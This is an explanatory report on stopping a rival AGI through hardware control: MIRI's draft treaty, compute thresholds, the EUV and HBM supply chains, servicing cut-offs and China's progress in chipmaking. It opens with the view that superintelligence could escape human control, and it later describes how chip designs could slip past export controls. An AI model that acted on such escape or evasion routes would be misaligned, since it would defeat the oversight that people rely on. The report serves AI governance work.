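# Controlling chip factories, installed hardware and consumer devices to stop a rival AGI

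## Why would someone trying to stop a rival AGI start with hardware?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. Superintelligence means a system substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Some researchers expect that a superintelligence built with present methods would escape human control and probably cause human extinction, and several have drafted plans to stop anyone from building one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) observes that the proposed international agreements rely largely on controlling hardware. Building today's leading AI systems takes enormous amounts of calculation on specialised chips, which someone has to make, ship, house and power.

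This report uses "the blocker" to mean whoever tries to prevent others from building AGI, which could be a coalition of states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published plan for such a coalition. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with extinction risk from AI, and contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries are a long way from such a treaty. In September 2026 they agreed only to hold talks, called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

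A single state could also act alone by restricting what others can buy. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that these rules provide no way to check what a buyer does with a chip, detect diversion through third countries, or stop a restricted party from renting the same computing power online. Unilateral action can also be combined with agreement. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, wants the United States to threaten to throttle China's progress to bring it into a mutual agreement on the pace of AI development.

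The last candidate is a guardian superintelligence, a system with a limited mandate to prevent catastrophes, in this case the creation of rival superintelligences. No such system exists. It would presumably be better than any government at finding and disabling machines, but it would have to deal with the same hardware.

### Chips compared with ideas, data and models

Making an AI system takes data, algorithms, computing power ("compute") and skilled people. The result is a trained model, essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) examines which of these a government could control, rating each on four properties by judgement rather than measurement.

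| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large AI data centres can be detected by their size and power use. The industry's standard unit is Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator (a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks) sold for data centres. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, networked closely enough to work on one task, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Buildings for such machines can cover several football fields. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that someone could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that an observer who finds the building still does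 not know which models its chips are training or running.

Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. A chip in use for one job is also unavailable for another. Information has neither property. Once people have downloaded a paper, they can keep copying it at almost no cost even if the original disappears, and the same is true of stolen or published model weights. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

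Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. No similar measure works for talent, since citation counts, for instance, vary by field and favour older researchers. In practice, though, Ansari's review of European Union, United States and United Kingdom rules found that all of them depend on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

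The fourth property, a concentrated supply chain, makes the other three useful worldwide. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

Controlling hardware could hold back a rival because compute has been a major ingredient in AI progress. According to figures cited by Sastry and colleagues, the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Better chips explain only part of that growth, since the computation a dollar buys took two years or more to double; developers mostly bought more chips. Compute and ability are only loosely linked, though. Some specialised systems do impressive things with very little compute, and a wholly different method of building AI might need far less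 than current ones. A rival who found such a method could avoid hardware controls.

### Why training comes first

Training creates a model by adjusting its weights over a huge number of examples. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training is the better place to intervene because it needs large clusters of chips. A single copy of a finished model may run on a few dozen chips, which are hard to detect, and anyone who gets the weights can make more copies. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on the use of AI cannot protect against the worst risks without rules on its development. According to Scher and colleagues, controlling training is enough only until someone trains a model that can do catastrophic harm when run. After that, a blocker must also control inference, which requires more invasive measures.

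The same chips can train AI models and run them for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* put OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip). OpenAI used it for research and training, and to serve around a billion people. Someone who wants to stop a rival AGI but keep existing chatbots running therefore has to find out what the chips are being used for as well as where they are.

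### Three kinds of hardware

A blocker who controls a few chip factories or their suppliers can track every new chip from the start, or stop production. Production is large, and the computing capacity it adds worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

The installed stock consists of the AI chips already made and sold, which closing a factory does not affect. Epoch AI's analysis *Largest AI Data Center* puts the world total at 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026. Scher and colleagues object to proposals that leave out old chips on the ground that new ones will soon far outnumber them. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total. A search that found 99 per cent of the March 2026 stock would still miss about 200,000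 H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

General-purpose devices are the computers, gaming cards and phones in homes and offices. Most writers prefer not to control them. Koopmanschap and Barten put consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors outside the scope of their analysis, and Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments exempt small-scale and non-AI computing, partly to protect privacy. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and their definition includes hardware not made for AI if someone can repurpose it effectively. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement puts an H100 at only 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

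The four properties do not make these groups equally easy to control. Concentrated supply helps with new production, and detectability helps with the large data centres that hold much of the installed stock. Neither helps much with a gaming PC bought three years ago.

### Counting computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, that is, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total number of FLOP measures how much computation a training run used, and FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works. Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent as 990 trillion (9.9 × 10^14) FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. How much a group of chips can do follows from one multiplication:

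total computation = number of chips × speed of each × share of time in useful work × duration

Take 16 H100s. On 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, an H100 runs twice as fast as on 16-bit ones, at a peak of about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so suppose that they achieve half of the peak, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. The group then performs

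16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 7.3 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or about two years. Both times double with 16-bit numbers.

In the formula, using more chips shortens the run proportionally. On the same assumptions, 1,000 H100s would finish the 10^24 run in 12 days and 10,000 would finish it in 28 hours, though very large clusters lose some of this speedup to communication. Capping the size of a cluster therefore sets a minimum time for a forbidden run, which gives a blocker more time to notice and respond.

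### The condition for success

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control. For a blocker this comes to an inequality:

computation available outside control < computation that a dangerous system needs

The left side is the computing power that one project could bring together and keep running until somebody stopped it. The world's phones can together do a great deal of arithmetic, but they count only to the extent that someone can make them work on the same task. The inequality also has to hold everywhere and all the time. People generally credit the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built weapons. Scher and colleagues cannot accept a record like that because they think one superintelligence anywhere is comparable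 in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

Both sides of the inequality change over time. The left side grows when chips leave the factories untracked, when faster chips fit the same computation into a smaller and less conspicuous building, or when better methods let distant machines train one model over ordinary internet connections. It shrinks as the blocker finds hidden chips and puts them under guard.

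The right side falls as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computation needed for a given capability drops threefold each year. If that rate held, a system that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need 10^22 in a little over four years, and the 16 chips could produce it in a week instead of two years. Restrictions on research might slow this decline but can hardly reverse it, because people do not unlearn published methods.

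Nobody knows how much computation a rival would now need to build an AGI. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why scaling laws, the usual forecasting tool, are of little help. They predict how well a model of a given size will guess the next piece of text, but no one has a dependable way to translate that score into abilities such as automating AI research. They also assume fixed algorithms and data, while both are improving fast. A limit on capabilities would address the danger more directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then it may be too late. Someone trying to stop a rival therefore has to limit computation, measured in FLOP, and guess where to set the limit.

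### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a limit they call the Strict Threshold and chose as a guess. For runs between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24, a developer must declare the run beforehand and open its code and data to review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. A separate cap of 10^23 applies to further training of models older than the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many have public weights that can't be recalled.

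To make these limits enforceable, the draft requires every set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility, open to inspection, within 120 days. Chips count as one set if they share a location, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned. Smaller groups of chips may have to move into a large data centre, where their owners would use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI likens them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, so few private individuals would come near the limit.

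The formula links the chip limit to the Strict Threshold. Anyone who stays at 16 chips needs 730 days for a forbidden run, a length MIRI calls unprecedented and one that might give the project away. The weak point is finding such a small cluster. MIRI says that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

The draft also requires chip factories to be monitored and shuts those that inspectors cannot monitor. If a project persists, the draft allows sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military strikes. It also bans research that would make AI generally more capable or the chip controls easier to evade. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats this ban as the second of the agreement's two main pillars, meant to cover what chip controls miss. Without the ban, the right side of the inequality would keep falling until the chip limit no longer offered any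 protection.

A limit of 10^24 FLOP is strict compared with other proposals. Of the plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, one would prohibit training above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^27. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 only as a trigger for extra duties. Scher and colleagues went lower out of caution and based their limit on the models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August of that year, had taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and did not seem dangerous in the relevant sense, so a slightly lower limit looked safe with the algorithms of the time. MIRI envisioned the agreement taking effect one to two years after November 2025 and warned that models trained with 10^24 FLOP would by then be more capable, "maybe much more capable". When Scher and colleagues republished the agreement in July 2026, they still described it in the abstract as technically sufficient "if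 implemented today", but evidence from 2025 models cannot support that claim for 2026 algorithms. Negotiators would have to set new numbers, which the draft allows.

A commenter on MIRI's post thought 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about 27 hours, might be enough for a superintelligence. The commenter argued that no one could practically enforce a limit that low, so a sound plan should not depend on enforcing it.

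## Which steps in chipmaking can be controlled at a few places?

An AI chip passes through many companies in several countries before it reaches a data centre. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) puts the supply chain for advanced chips at more than 1,000 steps. A blocker needs to control only one of them, if every maker of AI chips depends on that step and nobody can rebuild it elsewhere in time.

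### From design to wafer

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, owns no fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers). Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the market for the specialised software its engineers use to lay out billions of transistors. Khan listed this software among the products that only the United States and its allies could supply in 2021, but recommended restricting it only as a fallback, after controls on factory equipment and materials. Restricting it would delay new designs but do little to stop a rival quickly, because fabs could keep making chips from designs they already had.

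The finished design goes onto masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. The fab then repeats the same cycle for every layer, as ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 explains. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and coat it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the resist. After the resist is baked and developed, reactive gases etch away the unwanted material, and sometimes a beam of ions adjusts the electrical properties of the silicon. Then the remaining resist comes off and the next layer begins. Going from bare wafer to finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

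A fab cannot make chips without the equipment for every stage, so the less famous toolmakers matter too. One or two American or Japanese firms lead in many types of deposition equipment. According to older figures in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research supplied 91 per cent of plasma deposition tools and all electrochemical coating tools. Kokusai and Tokyo Electron of Japan supplied 84 per cent of another type of deposition tool. The Observatory singles out rapid thermal processing tools because several stages of fabrication need them and three firms held 90 per cent of the market.

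Unlike a machine, photoresist is used up with every wafer. Chinese firms are investing heavily in advanced resists, but Defense One (2024) expected slow progress. One older family of resists cannot form circuits finer than 2,000 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), which is more than a hundred times coarser than the finest lines in current chips.

### The EUV machine

The hardest equipment to replace is the EUV lithography machine. How fine a pattern any lithography machine can print follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

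smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ reflects the chipmaker's gains from refining the process. Immersion DUV lithography, the older method, shines deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. Its wavelength is 193 nm and its aperture is 1.35, so the ratio of wavelength to aperture is 143 nm. A standard EUV machine has a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an aperture of 0.33, which gives a ratio of 41 nm. At the same k₁, it prints features about three and a half times smaller.

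Chipmakers can make up part of the difference by exposing one layer several times with different masks. This extends immersion DUV down to the 7 nm generation, but it adds process steps and lowers the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). Generation names such as 7 nm and 3 nm are labels that no longer match any measured length on the chip.

Light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm is hard to produce and steer. In the machine's source, a powerful laser hits tens of thousands of tiny droplets of molten tin a second, turning each into a plasma hot enough to emit EUV light. Air absorbs this light, so it has to travel in a vacuum. Glass absorbs it too, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses, and even the mask is a mirror. Winston, in a newsletter article, counts about eleven reflections between source and wafer, each returning at most 70 per cent of the light. At most about 2 per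 cent (0.7¹¹) therefore reaches the wafer. Below the optics, a stage moves the wafer in step with the mask and keeps successive layers aligned to within a few nanometres. The machine's current standard model processes 220 wafers an hour.

Each machine has more than 100,000 components, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). ASML buys in about 80 per cent of its materials and parts by cost, and has 5,100 suppliers across all its products. Many EUV parts come from a single source. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT alone makes the optics, and ASML warns investors that a lasting loss of Zeiss would mean it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Anyone copying the machine would therefore also have to replicate what Zeiss and the makers of the laser and other unique parts produce. Someone trying to stop production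 of new machines could do so by controlling Zeiss, without controlling ASML.

Experience is just as hard to copy. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, but commercial chip production with EUV began only in 2019. Much of the work in between was testing and adjusting the tools alongside chipmakers. Low and colleagues argue that a machine that can produce light, or make a few working chips under controlled conditions, is still far from ready for factory production.

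New EUV machines would be easy to track. ASML delivered 48 of them in 2025, each about the size of a bus and priced at more than €200 million. It does all its manufacturing in nine towns and cities in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. ASML also has 98.7 per cent of the market for immersion DUV machines, where Nikon of Japan is the only other established maker. Fabs with EUV still need DUV, because it prints most of a chip's layers.

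### Logic, memory and packaging

The processor at the centre of an AI chip is a logic die, a piece of silicon cut from the wafer. The most relevant figure is therefore TSMC's share of the world's advanced logic production, which Epoch AI estimates at about 90 per cent. Across chips of every generation, TSMC earns 75 per cent of the revenue of fabs that make other companies' designs, Samsung 6 per cent and China's SMIC 5 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market researcher IDC, defines the industry more broadly and expects TSMC's share to be 44 per cent.

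The number of plants is also small. Most AI chips have been made with versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants can run, according to the treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the dangers of superintelligence. Designers are now moving to the 3 nm process.

These figures cover only the companies that make AI logic today, and more companies could make it. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm chips on the market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC. Samsung still has to improve its yield before it wins many orders. But if a blocker shut TSMC and ignored the other two, customers would have a strong reason to wait for Samsung's yield to improve.

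The logic die needs fast memory beside it, which high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides by stacking memory dies. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists only three companies in its HBM figures. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 per cent of the market, Samsung 33 and Micron 18. Samsung's share was 15 per cent a year earlier, so an established maker can expand quickly if another drops out. China's CXMT has reached 10 per cent of the market for DRAM, the ordinary memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM, but does not appear in the HBM figures.

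Advanced packaging joins the logic and memory dies, which can't work as an AI chip without it. In TSMC's method, CoWoS, the dies are placed side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring. The interposer then goes onto a base that connects it to the circuit board. Nvidia has booked more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 and 2027, according to Chen and Chen in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*.

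The apparent bottleneck in packaging is easing fast. According to Epoch AI, TSMC could process 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cites an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 a month for 2026. The output of EUV machines has not grown that fast.

The shortage has also created competitors to TSMC. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* describes how customers who could not get enough from TSMC turned to packaging contractors such as SPIL and Amkor. Intel replaces the full interposer with small silicon bridges, which should cost less. TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) reports that Intel plans high-volume production for customers in 2027. By August 2026, some packaging work was already moving from TSMC to Intel's plants in Malaysia, according to TrendForce's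 *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026).

Many electronics manufacturers can test packaged chips and assemble them into servers, so closing one would achieve little. Their records would still be useful to inspectors, because these are the last steps in which large numbers of AI chips pass through the same factories.

### From the narrowest step to the most porous

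The table lists the steps roughly by how hard it would be to get around someone who controlled them and blocked access. The replacement time for EUV machines is based on ASML's own history, and the other replacement times are judgements.

| Step | Who can do it | Where | Time for an outsider to replace | Specific to AI chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, with optics only from Zeiss | Nine ASML manufacturing locations | More than a decade | No |
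| Immersion DUV machines | ASML (98.7%), Nikon | ASML's and Nikon's plants | Many years | No |
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC (about 90%), Samsung, Intel | Two or three plants for TSMC's 5 nm process | Many years | No, about 12% of output |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | A small number of plants, mostly in South Korea | Several years | Yes, over 90% |
| Deposition and thermal tools | One to three main firms for many tool types | Mainly the United States and Japan | Several years | No |
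| Photoresists and masks | A limited group of firms in the US and allied countries | Several countries | Several years | No |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Intel, ASE, SPIL, Amkor, UMC | Taiwan, Malaysia and elsewhere | One to three years | Yes, over 90% of CoWoS |
| Design software | Three main firms | Anywhere, since people can copy software | Years, but old copies still work | No |
| Testing and server assembly | Many firms | Many countries | Months | Partly |

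The percentages in the last column come from Epoch AI's estimates for 2025. The four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took over 90 per cent of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other logic dies went into phones, PCs and other products. Stopping EUV machines or advanced logic would eventually stop production of the newest processors for all these products. Stopping HBM would affect almost nothing except AI, and only three companies make it. HBM is therefore the best place to start for a blocker who wants to leave the rest of the electronics industry alone, even though lithography is harder to replace.

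The steps also differ in how soon stopping them would reduce the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that a logic die leaves the fab roughly 16 weeks before the finished AI chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. If TSMC stopped making logic dies, finished chips would keep shipping for nearly four months, using dies that had already left the fab. Closing the packaging plants would end shipments in about two months. Stopping the sale of lithography machines would not reduce current output.

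### Refusing new machines

Lithography machines keep working after their maker stops selling them. About 95 per cent of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. The Netherlands prevented fabs in China from adopting EUV by keeping the machines out of the country, but a worldwide sales ban imposed now would leave several hundred EUV machines running in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and elsewhere.

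Such a ban would limit how fast the world can make chips, but the stock of chips would keep growing as long as the fabs ran. Output could rise too. In 2025 ASML upgraded machines already in customers' fabs to the latest speed, so a blocker would have to stop upgrades as well. Fabs could also double the supply of AI processors without new lithography machines by moving another 12 per cent of advanced logic production from phone chips to AI chips, provided that memory and packaging kept up.

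Denying a country chipmaking machines is still worthwhile as a long-term measure. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* propose stricter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips, because an AI chip is useful for only a few years while a factory can make new ones for many. Without such rules, a country could join an agreement, build up its own production and then leave.

### Withholding parts and servicing

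To stop existing fabs, a blocker could cut off the supplies and servicing they need to keep running. EUV machines need constant attention. Trumpf, the German company that makes their lasers, says it trains ASML's staff to carry out more than 95 per cent of service actions on Trumpf equipment and keeps a warehouse near ASML that can deliver parts every day of the year.

The most direct public evidence on how long an EUV machine would last without this support is a Bloomberg report of May 2024, which the Bangkok Post reproduced as *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. Its anonymous sources said the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, but they gave no number of days or weeks, and nobody appears to have published one. TSMC's engineers already do some routine maintenance themselves, and an owner who expected a cut-off could stockpile parts. Both would keep the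 machines running longer.

The same sources described a faster method, saying that ASML could shut down TSMC's EUV machines remotely and had reassured Dutch officials about this when they asked what would happen if China invaded Taiwan. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry all declined to comment. Mark Liu had hinted at something similar while he was TSMC's chairman, telling CNN that an invader would find the company's factory "non-operable". No one has publicly demonstrated the shut-off, and it is unclear whether an owner could defeat it by disconnecting the machine. The report covers only EUV, so it is not evidence that ASML can switch off the DUV machines that China's most advanced fabs depend on.

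The closest thing to a real test is the case of Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese start-up that was preparing to mass-produce memory chips when the United States cut it off from American parts in October 2018. American equipment makers recalled their engineers, and ASML left within days, abandoning work on a second line, according to Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018). A month later, accounts conflicted on whether production had stopped. SemiMedia's *The US ban has caused JHICC operations to stagnate?* (2018) cites reports of a complete shutdown and industry accounts that the plant was still running. In early 2019 the company had nearly run out of imported materials and was weeks from closing its line, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*.

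Withholding supplies can stop a fab within months, but Jinhua was an easy target because it was still installing equipment with its suppliers' help and had little experience of running the plant alone. A mature chipmaker with trained engineers, spares and second-hand machines to strip for parts would probably last longer.

Nobody has fully cut off servicing for the older DUV machines in Chinese fabs, so they don't show how much longer such machines could run without it. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that the machines might be inoperable by 2025 without maintenance and spare parts. They still worked, but ASML never stopped all servicing. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* describes rules that let ASML do basic maintenance but forbid significant upgrades, which Chinese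 fabs get elsewhere. ASML tells investors that customers may do more of their own servicing or find third parties to do it.

ASML's experience with its PAS 5500, a machine from the early 1990s, suggests that a determined owner might be able to keep chipmaking equipment running after original parts become unavailable. ASML redesigned the electronics and reverse-engineered what its records no longer explained, and it now expects to keep the machines running until at least 2035. An outsider would do this more slowly, and an EUV machine is far more complicated.

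American policy has been moving towards this kind of pressure. McGuire (2025) argued in testimony to a US House committee that foreign components and servicing help China keep its advanced equipment running. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* bill (2026) would have American officials press allied governments to refuse licences for both equipment and servicing at listed fabs. In November 2026, the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The dispute shows that concentration gives a single state only limited control. ASML is Dutch, its optics are German, and the most important logic and memory plants are in Taiwan and South Korea. Washington has a lot of influence over these suppliers and plants, but it needs their governments to cooperate.

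### Controlling the finished chips

A blocker could also let the factories run and control their output. Inspectors would register each AI chip at the packaging plant or earlier and track it to an approved data centre. The notes on If Anyone Builds It recommend monitoring HBM production, logic fabrication and every later stage, along with important inputs such as EUV machines. Phone and PC production could continue. Inspectors would have to stay in the plants permanently, and the scheme works only if they can tell which chips are AI chips.

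At present, AI accelerators can be told apart from phone processors. Both may come from the same fab and the same 3 nm process, but the accelerator has much more silicon devoted to multiplying matrices and large stacks of HBM next to it. It usually also has very fast links to other accelerators, which a phone doesn't need. Inspectors could recognise most current products from the package alone.

Inspectors can also count HBM stacks to check for unreported chips. An H100 has five working stacks. Suppose the memory makers ship 5 million stacks in a year and the packaging plants report 900,000 H100s, which would account for 4.5 million. The inspectors then have to find the other 500,000 stacks, enough for 100,000 unreported H100s. Collecting the figures is manageable because there are three memory makers, although damaged stacks and warehouse stock would make the real count less exact.

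Designers who wanted to avoid the controls could make AI chips harder to distinguish from ordinary ones. Matrix units alone are weak evidence of an AI chip, since recent phones and PCs contain small ones for AI features, and a designer could enlarge them slightly with each generation. Designers could also split a large processor into chiplets, smaller dies that a packaging plant joins together. Each chiplet would look more like an ordinary PC part, and a less closely watched plant could join them later.

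Companies can also design products that fall just below any numerical limit. After the United States restricted chips with fast links in October 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800, a version of its A100 with slower links and the same processing speed. Inspectors in the fab would be harder to fool than customs officers, because the masks contain the full layout of the die. But inspectors would need the right to examine the masks for every advanced chip, including the many unrelated to AI, and chip designers guard those layouts as trade secrets.

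Leaving out HBM would be the most awkward design change for the blocker. A designer could surround the processor with ordinary graphics memory, as gaming cards do. These chips would get data more slowly, so a project would need more of them, but they would not need TSMC's advanced packaging, and the blocker could not identify them by counting memory stacks. A blocker who widened the definition to catch them would soon be regulating gaming cards too.

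## How soon could a state make AI chips outside this supply chain?

China is the best test case because no other country has tried as hard to replace ASML or got as far. Huawei, a Chinese electronics company, designs AI chips that SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, already produces with a 7 nm process. But SMIC prints them on imported machines. China bought about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to Low and colleagues. It has no EUV machines because export controls keep them out.

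China probably won't be able to make competitive AI chips in bulk with its own lithography machines until the 2030s. A project that needs only a few thousand chips might not have to wait that long.

### Printing 7 nm chips with older machines

The densest wiring on a 7 nm chip has lines about 40 nm apart, measured centre to centre. Immersion DUV can't print lines closer than about 76 nm in one exposure. Multipatterning gets below this limit by building up a layer in several passes.

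In the simplest version, engineers divide the pattern between two masks. They print and etch every second line, coat the wafer with fresh resist, then print the missing lines in the gaps. Another version starts with a row of temporary ridges. The fab covers them with a thin film and etches it away everywhere except on the ridges' sides. It then removes the ridges, leaving two thin walls for each one. The walls act as a stencil for lines at half the original spacing. This produces only long parallel lines, so the fab needs more masks to cut them to length.

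Dividing a pattern between masks requires very accurate alignment, called overlay. If lines are 40 nm apart, the gaps between them are about 20 nm wide. ASML's best immersion machines have an overlay of 2.5 nm, an eighth of that gap, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. In December 2025 SMEE, the older of China's two main lithography companies, won a government contract for a machine with an overlay of 15 nm. An error of that size would close three-quarters of the gap, though the machine is meant for much coarser patterns.

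Multipatterning also uses up machine time. If a layer needs three exposures, a lithography machine gets through a third as many wafers, and every exposure brings its own coating, etching and cleaning. Each extra step is another chance to spoil a chip. A common approximation for yield is

share of chips that work = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 82 per cent of 1 cm² phone processors work, but only 20 per cent of 8 cm² AI processors do. If extra steps double the defects, the phone yield drops to 67 per cent and the AI yield to 4 per cent. Designers can reduce these losses by using smaller dies or switching off faulty parts. Even so, a new Chinese phone chip is weak evidence that the same process could make large AI chips. SMIC uses its most advanced process, sometimes described as 5 nm, to make a Huawei phone processor, but Low and colleagues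 believe its yield is not yet viable. American Affairs describes low and inconsistent yields at SMIC, which is pushing its ASML machines beyond their intended use. Yields can improve quickly, though. Low and colleagues credit Liang Mong Song, who came to SMIC from TSMC and Samsung, with raising its 14 nm yield from 3 to 95 per cent in less than a year.

Public figures for China's output of AI chips are rough and somewhat old. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026. A 910C has roughly 80 per cent of an H100's peak speed, so the planned output would equal about 480,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 per cent of the world's stock in March 2026.

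Memory may hold China back sooner than lithography. Huawei has announced its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CXMT is trying to make HBM too, but neither company has a visible share of the market yet.

### A forecast from ASML's history

Low and colleagues forecast when Chinese immersion DUV machines for 7 nm chips and EUV machines for 5 nm chips will be in large-scale commercial use. They use ASML's history as a base rate, a starting estimate drawn from similar efforts. One method takes the date China started work on a technology and adds the time the whole industry needed to bring it to maturity. The other matches China's best prototype with an old ASML machine and adds the years ASML then took to reach commercial use.

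| Machine | What took how long | Added to | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | First DUV research tool to TSMC's 7 nm production (1988–2018), 30 years | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| Immersion DUV | ASML's first DUV machine to TSMC's 7 nm production (1991–2018), 27 years | SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV | ASML's 2007 machines to its first 7 nm-capable model (2015), 8 years | Chinese prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
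| Immersion DUV | ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018), 11 years | Chinese prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV | Start of commercial development to 5 nm production (1997–2020), 23 years | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV | The same 23 years | Start of serious Chinese efforts, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV | ASML's 2008 demonstration tool to 5 nm production, 12 years | Chinese prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
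| EUV | ASML's 2006 demonstration tool to 5 nm production, 14 years | Chinese prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

Low and colleagues conclude that forecasts should start from the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. The rows agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because nearly all rest on one company's history.

China could develop EUV lithography faster than ASML did because it knows what worked. ASML tried xenon in its light source before it settled on tin, and a follower can skip that step. Former ASML employees have helped to build China's EUV prototype, and a team of about 100 recent graduates takes foreign components apart to copy them. Hackers have broken into ASML several times. The latest round of the Chinese state's main chip fund is worth $48 billion and explicitly targets lithography, whereas ASML's suppliers had to decide whether EUV would ever be profitable.

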